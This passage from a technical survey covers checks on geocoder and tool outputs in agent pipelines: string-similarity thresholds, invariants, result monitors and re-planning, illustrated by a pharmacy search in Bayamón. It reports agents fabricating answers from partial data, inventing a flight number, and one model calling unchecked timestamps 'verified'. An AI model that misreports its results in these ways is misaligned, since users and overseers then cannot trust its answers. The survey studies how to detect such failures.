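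In *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026) tested how much a region helps five embedding models link place names in news and Wikipedia texts to entries in a gazetteer, a database of place names and locations. The gazetteer had 51,249 places. When the models searched all the entries at once, they often chose places very far from the correct ones. In one search for descriptions of Australia, a model ranked Nelson, in New Zealand, above every major Australian city.

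Results improved when the search followed the gazetteer's hierarchy of continents, countries, provinces and cities. This mostly helped find the right broad area, with limited benefit for precise locations. In a pipeline, a region check could therefore rule out Massachusetts but do little to find the right house in Illinois.

An executor should compare the result with the user's original question, not with the query it sent, because the region to check against usually comes from the user's own words. If the executor left "Bayamón" out of its query, the house in Ponce matches every part of that query, and the mistake is detectable only by comparing the result with what the user wrote.

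### Reverse geocoding the result

Some tools return coordinates without a matched address. The executor can then reverse geocode the coordinates and compare the resulting address with the user's.

This comparison would reveal the mismatch between "Ponce" and "Bayamón", whereas Padilla's round-trip offset would be close to zero for the house in Ponce. But reverse geocoding can cause false alarms. In Padilla's 20 largest Google errors, the reverse step itself returned the wrong municipality.

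Even with all these repairs, some errors get through:

- The address is right but the point is wrong. HERE's point on the highway, 1,222 m from the house, could pass because the text still names the right address.
- Two streets in the same municipality share a name. If the comparison leaves out the urbanización, 12 Calle 5 in one development matches 12 Calle 5 in another.
- The geocoder copies the user's text into its "matched address" field. The score is then 1 whatever the coordinates are, so the executor needs the reverse geocoding step.
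- The user didn't give enough information. A request for "Springfield" matches every Springfield equally well.

### How well do string scores work on place names?

Santos and colleagues tested 13 string similarity measures on five million pairs of names from GeoNames, a worldwide gazetteer. Half of the pairs were alternative names for the same place, often in different languages or alphabets, so guessing would have been right half the time. They tuned the threshold for each measure.

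| Method | Accuracy | Share of true matches found |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance (also counting swapped neighbouring letters), threshold 0.55 | 65.1% | 41.4% |
| Best single measure | 65.2% | 42.3% |
| Random forest combining all 13 measures | 78.7% | 79.8% |

The 13 measures all scored between 59% and 65%, so choosing among them mattered less than choosing the threshold. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did much better.

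The published precision and recall for edit distance at its best threshold imply that it rejected 59% of the true matches and accepted 11% of the false ones. If a geocoder is right 95% of the time, checking 1,000 of its results this way would raise about 557 false alarms, correctly flag 44 wrong places and miss 6.

A real check on a geocoder should do far better than this, because the two names are normally in the same language and often identical, whereas Santos and colleagues excluded true matches that differed only in capital letters. But the calculation shows why a threshold needs testing on correct results as well as wrong ones, since each false alarm leads to a question to the user or another tool call.

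Thresholds also transfer badly to other datasets. Santos and colleagues applied the same thresholds to 3,000 pairs from Wikipedia lists, where many of the true matches were historical or foreign names and the false ones were chosen to look similar. Eleven of the 13 measures fell below 50% accuracy, worse than guessing. "Cologne" and "Köln", two names for the same city, had an edit score of just 0.29.

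The best measure also depends on the country. According to Santos and colleagues, Recchia and Louwerse (2013) found in *A comparison of string similarity measures for toponym matching* that counting shared runs of letters worked best for Romance and Germanic names, edit distance for Taiwan, and variants of the Jaro measure for China and Japan. They recommended testing several measures on names from the country in question.

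String measures work particularly poorly across alphabets. "London" and "Лондон" have an edit score of 0. In *Toponym Matching Through Deep Neural Networks*, Santos, Murrieta-Flores and colleagues trained a neural network on the GeoNames pairs and reached 88.7% accuracy, with the largest gains where the alphabets differed. The network still failed to match "Abertawe" with "Swansea" and wrongly matched "San Joaninho" with "Sao Joanico". *Symphonym* (2026) instead compares how names sound.

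None of this helps when different places have the same name. In the GeoNames data, 180,453 pairs of names were identical apart from capitals and accents, and 12,520 of those (7%) referred to different places. Even a perfect name matcher would get all 12,520 wrong. The 7% depends on how the researchers chose the pairs, so it isn't the rate a geocoder would face.

A threshold is safer when the candidates already come from the right area. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) uses an edit score of 0.85 to match a model's answers to a given list of venues when small formatting differences prevent an exact match. Without such a list, it combines name similarity with the venue's distance from the neighbourhood's centre. The same 0.85 threshold, applied to addresses across a whole country, would accept the wrong Springfield and reject "Saint Petersburg"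 as a match for "St. Petersburg".

### From similar names to metres

*ReaGeo* (2026) measured how far off the resulting location is, which accuracy on pairs of names doesn't show. It used about 24,000 searches, place names and addresses from Beijing. The matching methods had to find the place, which is harder than checking one a geocoder has already found.

| Method | Mean error, rural | Mean error, urban | Urban results within 100 m |
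|---|---|---|---|
| Place-name extraction and edit distance | 5,017 m | 2,946 m | 57.9% |
| Embedding search | 924 m | 199 m | 75.3% |
| Baidu Maps geocoder | 2,018 m | 348 m | 66.4% |
| Tencent Maps geocoder | 1,689 m | 204 m | 69.9% |

Edit-distance matching was usually accurate in the city but occasionally very wrong. It put 77.1% of urban results within 500 m of the correct location, but the mean error was 2,946 m, so the rest must have been more than 11 km off on average. Those were probably matches to similar names elsewhere. When the test added phrases such as "200 meters south of", the mean urban error rose to 6,791 m because the extra words increased the edit distance to the correct address.

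Embedding search did better than both commercial geocoders, but the comparison favours it because the correct locations came from Amap, a rival map service, and the search could use Amap data for the surrounding areas.

### How agents choose among candidates

A geocoder may return several candidates, and a pipeline that keeps only the first one discards evidence that the name was ambiguous. *SpatialWebAgent* (Zheng, Fang and Chen, 2025) criticises earlier systems for doing this and gives Burwood, a suburb of both Sydney and Melbourne, as one example.

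The system extracts place names from a text and sends them to Nominatim. If Nominatim returns several places, a language model chooses among them by administrative region. The system also lists all the candidates on a separate page so a person can confirm the choice.

This works when the text contains a clue. In "from Burwood to Sydney Town Hall", the mention of Sydney Town Hall suggests that Burwood is the Sydney suburb. Another of their examples is a request for the area 3 km south of Burwood, which doesn't favour either city. The model can still pick one, and the user can then catch a wrong choice only by checking the candidate list.

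Zheng and colleagues tested how well models extract place names and combine map functions. GPT-4o chose the right functions for 87 of 100 complex requests. They didn't separately test how often the model picks the right candidate, so it's unclear how much better the model's choice is than taking the first result.

*Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (2026) describes an agent that searches GeoNames, optionally within one country, then selects an entry and adds a note such as "Buenos Aires is where the earthquake happened". A fuser that received both the coordinates and the note could compare the note with the question.

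The GeoQA portal, a multi-agent system for questions about map data, matches the meaning of names and categories. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Barrier-free GeoQA Portal*, describe its search in four steps:

1. Look for an exact match with a table, category or place name in the database.
2. If there is none, use embeddings to find the 50 most similar entries.
3. Have a "Quality Checker" agent remove the ones that don't fit the request.
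4. If nothing is left, have another agent reword the request, and search again.

In one example, matching a request for "greenery spaces" by embedding score alone returned grass, meadow and greengrocer. The Quality Checker then removed greengrocer, since a language model can easily distinguish a vegetable shop from a green space.

Feng and colleagues compared this design with a plain embedding search over joined names and categories. On 100 requests that avoided the database's wording, such as asking where to get a vehicle cleaned when the category is "car wash", precision rose from 84% to 95% and recall from 45% to 78%. On 100 requests that used the exact wording, precision rose from 95% to 100% and recall from 68% to 100%.

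This improvement can't all be credited to the Quality Checker, because the full design also added exact matching, separate handling of names and categories, and rewording. The Quality Checker checks only the places found in the database, not the search area, which comes from Nominatim. If Nominatim returned the wrong district, every park and pharmacy the Quality Checker approved could be in the wrong part of the country.

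Agent systems therefore use fuzzy matching, but no agent study appears to have measured the effect of removing only that check. In the closest test, from outside agent research, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* matched GeoNames entries by name, with and without a search based on shared runs of letters. Removing that search lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 70.1 to 67.3, even though embeddings supplied extra candidates in its place. But that system used string similarity to find candidates, so the result doesn't show how many wrong places a pipeline would catch by comparing a geocoder's answer with the user's request.

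## Which automatic checks stop a wrong value or a wrong final answer?

Ordinary code can run many checks, such as comparing a geocoder's matched address with the user's words. A pipeline can run them before any agent uses a value that a tool returns, and before the user reads the answer that the fuser writes. Kraishan recommends checking values as they enter an agent's context, because errors that agents miss don't show up in a system's error counts either.

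### Schemas, units and ranges

A schema check tests whether a result has the expected fields and types, for example whether the latitude is present and is a number. The Gulf Climate Agent also checks units after each call, and its tools return the units, time and location with each value. Sheikh and colleagues didn't measure how much these checks improved the answers.

A schema check doesn't catch a house in the wrong city, because the data still has the right structure. Padilla cites a survey of 92 papers on testing web services, which found that existing methods mostly test whether a service responds and whether the response has the right structure. They don't test whether the content is true.

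*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) studied the checks that agent systems place around their calls to language models. It found schema or type checks on replies in 32 systems, and checks against a range or list of allowed values in 24. In general, the code did more to recover from failures than to validate replies. One stock-trading system asks its model for at most eight indicators with exact names, but the code only checks that the reply contains a tool call. These checks cover what a model writes rather than what a tool returns, so they only hint at how developers handle output from tools such as geocoders.

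### Six invariants for the pharmacy search

An invariant is a property that every correct result must have. A range is a simple example, since no latitude exceeds 90 degrees. More useful invariants relate a result to something else the pipeline knows, such as the user's question or an earlier result. Here are six for the pharmacy search:

| Invariant | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The address point lies inside the municipality the user named | The house in Ponce; a lost minus sign; swapped latitude and longitude | A point 1,222 m off but still in Bayamón; another Calle 5 in Bayamón |
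| If the user gave a house number, the precision label is "ROOFTOP" | The centre of Bayamón, if its label is accurate | A wrong building with the label "ROOFTOP" |
| Every pharmacy lies inside the square that reaches 2 km each way from the address | A default radius of 20 km; a radius of 2 degrees | A square around the wrong point; a pharmacy missing from the list |
| Each distance is in metres and within 1% of the distance that code recomputes from the stored coordinates | Degrees in place of metres; Web Mercator's 5% excess; coordinates swapped in the request | A wrong address point, which spoils both calculations |
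| The time carries a zone, and its offset is the one Puerto Rico uses | UTC time; New York time in December | Outdated opening hours |
| The weekday of the timetable row matches the local date | The Saturday row on a Friday | Holiday hours; hours listed under the wrong pharmacy |

Small details determine how much these checks catch. For example, a check on the time has to compare the time's UTC offset with Puerto Rico's, because a check that only requires a time zone would also accept "Saturday 01:00 UTC".

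The municipality check can also raise false alarms. In Padilla's data, 319 of the delivery records (1.0%) lay in municipalities next to Bayamón, and people who live near a boundary may well name the neighbouring city. Asking the user about such a result is safer than rejecting it.

Of Google's 1,322 results that were more than 2 km off, the municipality check would catch the 20 in the wrong municipality. The other 1,302 were between 2 and 10 km off, and many were probably still in Bayamón. The check would help even less with rural homes whose coordinates ended up near the highway. Of the 584 such cases that Padilla counted, 215 (37%) were at least 500 m from the dwelling, but usually still on or beside the right property.

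The 1,222 m error from the earlier example passes all six checks. The wrong point is in Bayamón and is labeled "ROOFTOP". The pharmacies lie inside the square around it, the recomputed distances match, and the time is right.

Range checks also miss a correct value that is attached to the wrong thing. Tao and Yin describe a case in which a tool returned an experiment's treatment-group result, −0.145, under the label "Control". The number was plausible because it was a real result. An agent found the mistake only by checking the original rows to see which group the number came from. In the pharmacy search, B's 24-hour timetable listed under C's name would pass every check in the table.

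A passed check can also mislead an agent that reads too much into it. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that didn't test whether the locations in its evidence were plausible, then concluded that the timestamps were verified and consistent. It is therefore safer to pass the fuser a note such as "inside Bayamón: yes" than "location verified".

### Blocking a bad result or warning about it

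When a result fails a check, the software can block it. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, give every tool a precondition, which must hold before an agent may call it, and a postcondition, which its result must satisfy. The system keeps a store of trusted values and updates it like this:

new store = old store + result, if the result satisfies the postcondition

new store = old store, if it doesn't

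The house in Ponce would fail the municipality check, so it would never be saved to the store. The pharmacy search couldn't run, because its precondition would require a trusted address point.

GPT-5.2 solved 35.5% of a set of location and navigation tasks with ToolGate, 18.9% with plain ReAct and 30.0% with the best other method Liu and colleagues tested. ToolGate also changes how the model finds and ranks tools, so these scores don't show how much the postconditions contributed.

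When a check blocks results, a false alarm throws away a correct one. The alternative is to keep the result and attach a warning.

### Learning invariants from correct runs

Somebody has to think of the six pharmacy invariants and write them down, and a pipeline with dozens of tools would need hundreds. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, generate them automatically. Their program goes through records of runs in which nothing went wrong and does the following for each tool:

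1. Note which fields appear in every result, and what type of value each field holds.
2. Find fields that repeat part of the request. If the agent asks about a flight, the result should carry the same flight number. This rule needs at least two examples.
3. Find numbers that are always positive, such as prices, with at least three examples.
4. Find fields that take only a few values, such as currencies. This needs at least four examples and allows at most eight different values.
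5. Find pairs of numbers with a fixed linear relationship (at least four examples) and pairs of dates that always come in the same order (at least two).

An invariant must hold without exception. The program extracted 15,041 invariants from 400 workflows in under two seconds, without calling a language model. The invariants form five overlapping sets, each extracted without a fifth of the tasks, so that no task was checked against invariants derived from it.

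For a Puerto Rico geocoder whose requests and results both have a city field, this procedure would learn that the two cities must match, which would catch the house in Ponce. It would also learn that latitudes are positive. But it has no rule for numbers that are always negative, so it would accept a longitude that had lost its minus sign.

When a result breaks an invariant, the monitor leaves the result unchanged and adds a notice, which Panthi and Abdelfattah call a receipt. In one run, a weather tool returned a temperature as a string instead of an integer. The receipt included the tool, the field, the expected and actual types, and a suggestion to call the same tool again or use a similar one from another provider. The agent could follow or ignore this advice.

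### How much the warnings helped

The main test used ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step workflows in which tools fail and other tools can often replace them. Panthi and Abdelfattah ran four DeepSeek and Qwen models on 80 difficult workflows with silent errors. They then repeated the experiment with MiniMax M3 and tried the method in two other simulated environments, an online shop (τ-bench) and a set of everyday apps (AppWorld).

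| Test | Fault | Completed without monitor | Completed with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze, four models | Various silent errors | 35 of 320 | 90 of 320 |
| ToolMaze, MiniMax M3 | Various silent errors | 5 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Online shop, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Order status that doesn't exist | 6 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Online shop, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Totals that don't add up | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
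| Everyday apps, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Missing field or wrong type | 25 of 32 | 25 of 32 |

In the main test, completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1% with the monitor. The prompt already warned agents that tools may return unexpected data, so this gain was in addition to any effect of the warning. Most runs still failed, including seven that had succeeded without the monitor.

The monitor helped when a fault would otherwise have stopped the agent from finishing. When most agents finished despite the fault, the monitor could rescue few runs and harmed about as many as it rescued. It is unclear which group a map pipeline would belong to, because a wrong coordinate doesn't stop a run but often makes its answer wrong.

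Panthi and Abdelfattah also compared receipts with a second language model that reviewed each tool call before it ran. Over 160 runs, agents completed 29 tasks with no help, 35 with the reviewer and 53 with receipts. Receipts raised the cost by 7%, and the reviewer raised it by 498%. The comparison somewhat favours receipts because the reviewer judged calls rather than results.

### False alarms and missed faults

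On the ToolMaze tasks, the monitor flagged 79.6% of silent errors and 1.39% of correct results. An earlier version that checked only the schema flagged 55% of silent errors and 18% of correct results.

A false-alarm rate of 1.39% is low, but false alarms add up over a run. If they are independent, a run with seven tool results has about a 9% chance of at least one. They also make up a large share of all warnings when errors are rare. Suppose a tool returns 10,000 results and 1% are wrong:

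- The monitor flags about 80 of the 100 wrong results.
- It also flags about 138 of the 9,900 correct ones.
- So only 37% of its warnings are about a real error.

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested what false alarms do by running 114 pairs of workflows without any faults. Agents completed 74 with the monitor and 74 without it. Behind that tie, five runs succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it. The true effect could lie anywhere between a loss and a gain of 5.3 percentage points. Combining the worst case here with the smallest plausible gain on faulty runs (11.25 points) gives the share of faulty tasks, p, above which the monitor would still help:

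11.25p > 5.26(1 − p), so p > 0.32

Few working pipelines have faults in a third of their tasks. By the best estimates, the monitor does no net harm no matter how rare faults are, so the case for using it depends on false alarms being as harmless as they seemed.

Panthi and Abdelfattah also ran the monitor on 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public web services, and it flagged 0.80% of those they held back for testing. They didn't check every flag, but some were clearly silent errors. For instance, an airport service had returned the message "invalid ident" in a response that counted as successful.

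The monitor did much worse on faults that its designers didn't have in mind. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents 22 silent failures from eight weeks of running a real agent system. Panthi and Abdelfattah derived eight kinds of fault from these failures, and whoever wrote the faults had not seen the monitor's invariants. The monitor detected only about 46% of these faults. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, it caught 25 of 30 faults that appeared in a structured value, but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text. It caught none of the 8 results that had been cut short.

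In the runs without a monitor, a corrupted value reached a later call or the final answer in 27 of the 122 cases where this could be traced. Of those 27 cases, 17 still counted as successes, so a team that watched only its success rate would have missed most of them.

### The list of tools did the work

A receipt describes a fault and also lists tools that could help. Panthi and Abdelfattah separated the two by attaching a general warning ("This result may be unreliable") to every result, with or without the list. Two DeepSeek models ran 57 workflows each:

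| Added to every result | Completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 of 114 |
| Warning only | 30 of 114 |
| Warning and list of tools | 43 of 114 |

The warning alone made almost no difference, and the list added 11.4 percentage points. In another comparison, a precise description of the fault did no better than the general warning when both came with the list (40 against 43 of 114). Timing hardly mattered either, as agents completed 33 workflows when the warning and list came with the faulty result and 32 when they came with the next correct result.

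These experiments were too small to detect differences below about 18 points, so a precise description may still help a little. The test without the list also put its warning on every result, which gave agents good reason to ignore it. A warning that appeared only rarely might work better, even without a list.

Still, the finding fits the results for Kaynar and colleagues' honesty prompt and the other instructions to be careful, which had little effect. An executor warned that its coordinates are suspect also needs options for dealing with them. A useful receipt for a geocoder would name a second geocoder or suggest asking the user.

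The agents and monitor worked in a single loop here. In a multi-agent pipeline, the receipt would go to the executor that called the tool and would reach the fuser only if the executor passed it on. Storing the receipt in a typed field next to the coordinates would prevent a summary from dropping it.

### Silent ingestion

Checks on the final answer can catch errors that the executors missed. Kaynar and colleagues tested such checks in RetryRealistic, an environment with real files, databases, a local web server and a command line. Four agents (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) worked on 30 tasks with nine kinds of fault, in 2,100 faulted runs.

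Each run ended in a correct answer, an honest failure (the agent reported that it couldn't get the data), or a fabricated answer. Kaynar and colleagues count any wrong or unsupported value as fabricated, even one that the agent calculated correctly from bad data.

| Fault | If the agent repeats the call | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | Partial again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
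| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Fails again | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Fails again | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program ends with an error | Fails again | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Fails again | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
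| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial results led to the most fabrication by far. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct total was $48,750. The true fabrication rate for partial results is probably higher than the measured 38.3%, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the output had nothing to cut and stayed the same.

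In runs with a lasting, visible fault, agents fabricated answers less often when they retried the failing call more. They fabricated in 7.0% of runs with three or more retries and in 20.7% of runs with at most one. When the data was partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. They had accepted the data when they first received it, which Kaynar and colleagues call silent ingestion.

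In a further experiment that supports this explanation, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the faulty call the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it refused the request. A place-search service that returns two of the four nearby pharmacies is therefore probably more dangerous than one that returns none.

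### Four checks on the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues then added a "Monitor", which has two parts. The first is a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that watches the run once an error has appeared and can give the agent advice, at most five times. The second checks the final answer in four stages:

1. Grounding: code extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. If none of them appears there, the answer goes back to the agent.
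2. Surfacing: if the answer contains no value that code can check, the agent has to restate its result.
3. Recomputing: if the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code calculates it from the rows the tools returned. If the numbers differ, the answer goes back. This happens before the grounding stage can reject anything, since a correct total often doesn't appear in any tool output.
4. Drift: a language model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

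If the check rejects an agent's answer, the agent may revise it once. Code does most of the checking because an earlier version, which only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

| Outcome | No Monitor | Without the drift stage | Full Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
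| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

The weakest agents gained most, with Llama-3.1-8B going from 19% to 39% correct. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. Some of the overall gain may come from the stronger model's advice rather than the final checks, and the published comparison doesn't separate the two.

The Monitor helped much less with partial results. Fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and without the drift stage it rose slightly, to 40.7%. The Monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs, because it starts working only after an error and a truncated result doesn't look like one.

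### Why a grounded answer can be wrong

Waking the Monitor earlier wouldn't have solved the problem. The agent that reported 32,000 dollars had added up the rows it received, and code would get the same total from those rows.

The pharmacy search with the address 1,222 m too far north would also pass all four stages. The fuser answers that A and D are open, and that D closes at 22:00 and is 1.75 km away, when it is actually 2.38 km away. The grounding stage finds 1.75 km in the geometry tool's output and 22:00 in the timetable. Code counts two open pharmacies, as the fuser did, and the answer addresses the user's question.

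A grounding check compares the answer with the tool outputs, so it can catch errors introduced after the tools return, but not errors already in the outputs. For example, it would catch the flight number F1234567, which an agent in TravelPlanner made up when its search found nothing.

Other work also distinguishes faithfulness to tool outputs from correctness. *ParaAgent* (2026), a study of agents that call tools in parallel, grades the two separately, so an agent can report a wrong tool result faithfully. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gives a report the top score for faithfulness if every number in it can be traced to a verified tool output. This standard is stricter than the Monitor's grounding stage, which accepts an answer if one of its main values appears in a tool output, even an unverified one.

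Calling tools again to check an answer doesn't guarantee better evidence. Tao and Yin ran 1,572 trials in which a tool could return corrupted data repeatedly. In 101 of them, the agent made a fresh check and still gave the corrupted answer. In 78 of those 101, every relevant check had also returned corrupted data.

To catch a truncated result, code needs information from outside the remaining rows. Many services return the total number of matches along with a list. If the total is four and the list has two pharmacies, the check can flag the list before it reaches the fuser.

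In a multi-agent pipeline, the grounding check also needs access to the original tool outputs. If it compares the answer with an executor's summary, it will accept any mistake the executor made in that summary.

### Does reasoning help?

When Kaynar and colleagues removed their agents' chain of thought, the fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% with partial results, while correct answers stayed at about 45.5%. Agents that would have admitted failure made up an answer instead. Yet Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than non-reasoning models from the same families.

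Both findings can be true, because the studies compared different things. Kaynar and colleagues compared some written reasoning with none, while Kraishan compared some reasoning with more, since the ordinary models in that study were also told to work step by step. A little reasoning may let an agent note that a result looks incomplete, while further reasoning goes mostly into deciding what to do next.

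The studies also measured different outcomes. Kaynar and colleagues graded final answers, whereas Kraishan counted only the problems that agents wrote about, which leaves out a reasoning model that switched tools without saying so. Kraishan's 9.3 points cover timeouts and other obvious failures as well as silent errors, and an agent can handle a timeout without mentioning it.

A third comparison, by Panthi and Abdelfattah, fits this account. They gave two DeepSeek models up to 8,192 tokens for thinking on the ToolMaze tasks. Without the monitor, the models completed 27 of 160 workflows whether or not they had the extra thinking. With the monitor, they completed 55 with the extra thinking and 50 without it.

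It therefore seems sensible to let executors and the fuser write a few sentences of reasoning before they use a result, but not to replace the checks with a reasoning model. The benefit may be even smaller for a geocoder's coordinates, since an agent can't verify them by reasoning.

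## When does re-planning repair a run, and when does it repeat the error?

Suppose a check flags the house in Ponce after the search executor has already used its coordinates. With a fixed plan, the pipeline can only stop or carry on with the wrong location. Re-planning means changing the remaining steps after seeing a result or a failure. It can repair the run if the new steps get better information. If they send the same text to the same geocoder, or reuse the list of pharmacies in Ponce, the error recurs.

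### A fixed plan and a loop on the same questions

Wu and colleagues compared SpatialAgent's fixed plan with its ReAct loop on 5,025 questions about images and video, using two sizes of the Qwen3-VL model.

| | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, model alone | 42.5% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy, fixed plan | 48.9% | 52.8% |
| Accuracy, loop | 50.3% | 53.8% |
| Breakdowns, fixed plan | 113 (2.3%) | 414 (8.2%) |
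| Breakdowns, loop | 1 | 1 |

The loop was about one point more accurate than the fixed plan, but with the larger model it took 9.3 seconds per question instead of 5.4. With that model, the fixed plan did better in six of the ten question categories, including counting and object size. The loop made up for this mainly on camera position and movement (58.1% against 48.7%) and temporal reasoning (51.8% against 43.4%).

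The breakdowns are loud failures, in which the agents produced malformed output or got stuck in an endless loop. The software then let the model answer alone. This fallback may explain much of the larger model's result. If the 414 questions were typical, each lost the 7.9 points that the fixed plan otherwise added, which lowers the overall score by 0.65 points, more than half of the 1.06-point gap between the two modes. For the smaller model, by the same calculation, the fallback explains only 0.15 points of the 1.37-point gap.

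The loop is more stable, but we don't know whether it is better at correcting silent errors, because Wu and colleagues didn't count how often either mode recovered from a wrong tool result.

### A re-planning algorithm

An agent that reads every result still has to work out which of them to distrust. This is much easier if the software records, for each result, the request that produced it and the earlier results it used. Re-planning can then work as follows:

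1. **Trigger.** Check every result as it arrives. Re-plan if a check fails, a tool returns an error, a list is unexpectedly empty, or the user objects.
2. **Trace back.** Follow the record from the problem to the earliest result that could have caused it. If a pharmacy turns out to be in Ponce, the place service may be fine and the address point wrong.
3. **Discard.** Mark that result as invalid, along with everything computed from it.
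4. **Inform the planner.** Give it the user's question, the results that are still valid, the reason for re-planning and the requests already tried. Keep the discarded values in a log, where no agent can use them by accident.
5. **Plan again.** The new plan has to change something that could change the outcome, such as the wording of the request, the tool, or what the pipeline knows from the user.
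6. **Stop.** Answer once every step has a valid result. If no untried request is left, or after three new plans, tell the user what remains unconfirmed.

Step 3 needs some care because results can depend on the bad value indirectly. The set to discard grows until there is nothing left to add:

D₀ = {the bad result}

Dₙ₊₁ = Dₙ plus every result that used something in Dₙ

In the pharmacy search, a wrong address point spoils nearly everything:

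| Result | What it used | Keep or discard? |
|---|---|---|
| Address point | The user's address | Discard (the bad result) |
| Local time | Time of the request, Puerto Rico's time zone | Keep |
| List of pharmacies with their hours | Address point | Discard |
| Distances | Address point, list | Discard |
| Which pharmacies are open | List, local time | Discard |
| Draft answer | All of the above | Discard |

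The system can keep the local time only because the executor took the time zone from the words "Puerto Rico". If the executor had looked up the zone from the coordinates, the system would have to discard the local time too.

The rule also discards some correct information, such as Pharmacy A's opening hours, which don't depend on where the user lives. But fetching the hours again takes one call, which is easier than working out which parts of a bad list are safe to keep.

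A planner needs more than a sentence of prose from its executors. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes Leni, a business-analysis agent whose executors return typed results with a value, a citation, a confidence flag and an error class. The planner compares these fields with the task before it commits to the next step. The error class lets it distinguish "the service timed out", where the same call may work in a minute, from "no such address", where it won't.

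Software can also enforce the discarding. In *SpatialClaw*, Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) built an agent that analyses images and video by writing Python code. Each result carries the numbers of the video frames it came from. If the agent combines an object's outline from one frame with the 3D points of another, the software raises an error, even though the arrays would fit together. A map pipeline could do the same by labelling every result with the address point it used. The geometry executor would then get an error if it tried to measure distances from the new point to the pharmacies found around the old one.

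### Repairing the pharmacy search twice

The address that the geocoder placed 1,222 m too far north passes all six invariants, so the automatic checks don't trigger anything. But suppose the pipeline shows the user a map with its draft answer, "A and D are open", and the user moves the pin to the right house. The address point is now 18.3850, −66.1600, and the time is still 21:00 on Friday.

In a run with discarding, the software deletes the old point, the pharmacy list, the distances, the comparison of hours and the draft answer. The planner then has a confirmed address and a local time but no pharmacies, so it schedules a new search. The place service returns A, B, C and D. The geometry tool puts D at 2.38 km, which is too far, and C is closed. The fuser correctly answers that A and B are open and that A closes in an hour.

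**Without discarding** earlier results, the system adds the new point to the history. Because the history shows that the pharmacy search succeeded, the planner requests only new distances. The old list contains A and D but not B, which was 2.65 km from the wrong point. (C is closed and can be ignored again.) The geometry tool correctly returns 0.69 km for A and 2.38 km for D, which rules out D. The fuser then returns A as the only open pharmacy, with a closing time an hour away.

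This second answer is harder to catch than the original mistake. The address, the distance to A and A's hours are all correct. Both A and D lie inside the square around the correct address, so the invariants still hold. The only sign of the bad coordinate is that B is missing, and no check on the remaining values can detect that.

Another, simpler failure can occur when both address points remain in the history and a later executor uses the old one. The run then produces the original answer again, even though the repair appeared to have worked.

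The house in Ponce shows why step 5 matters. If the executor left out the urbanización and the city, a new plan that restores them will probably fix the problem. If the executor sent them and the geocoder ignored them, the planner has to reword the request, ask the user or switch tools.

### Which problems start a repair?

Most agents re-plan after something has visibly gone wrong. Redd, Zhe and Wang (2025), in *From Queries to Insights*, tested an agent that answers questions about check-ins, which are records of people visiting shops, stations and other places in New York and Tokyo. A small specialised model writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The agent runs the query and tries again if the result is incomplete, empty or erroneous.

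The agent answered 32 of 35 questions correctly (91.4%). The same SQL model with a single attempt and no feedback answered 10 (28.6%).

Retrying can't account for the whole difference. The agent called the SQL model 1.51 times per question on average, or about 18 extra calls over the whole test, but it got 22 more questions right. If it called the model at least once for every question, at least four of those 22 needed only one call. The agent also used a second model, Mistral Large, to reword and split up questions, and it could look up the database's columns and some sample rows. Redd and colleagues leave measuring each part's contribution to future work.

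In two similar requests, the result depended on how the agent handled a mismatch between the user's wording and the database's category names. When a user asked for a map of all laundromats, the database had no category with that name. The agent searched the category names for "laundry" and "wash", found "Laundry Service" and mapped 721 check-ins. But when a user asked for check-ins at "Pizza Joints", the agent took the phrase literally and missed categories such as "Pizza Place".

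A search for every category containing "pizza" would have solved this, and Redd and colleagues recommend requiring this search when there is no exact match. Fuzzy matching with a high threshold wouldn't have helped, because "Pizza Joints" and "Pizza Place" have an edit score of only 0.5.

An empty result can also be correct. Another question was about all check-ins in February 2015, but the data end in February 2013, so the right answer is that there are none. An agent that kept broadening its search until it found something would have made the answer worse. To tell the cases apart, the planner needs information on which dates and categories the database covers.

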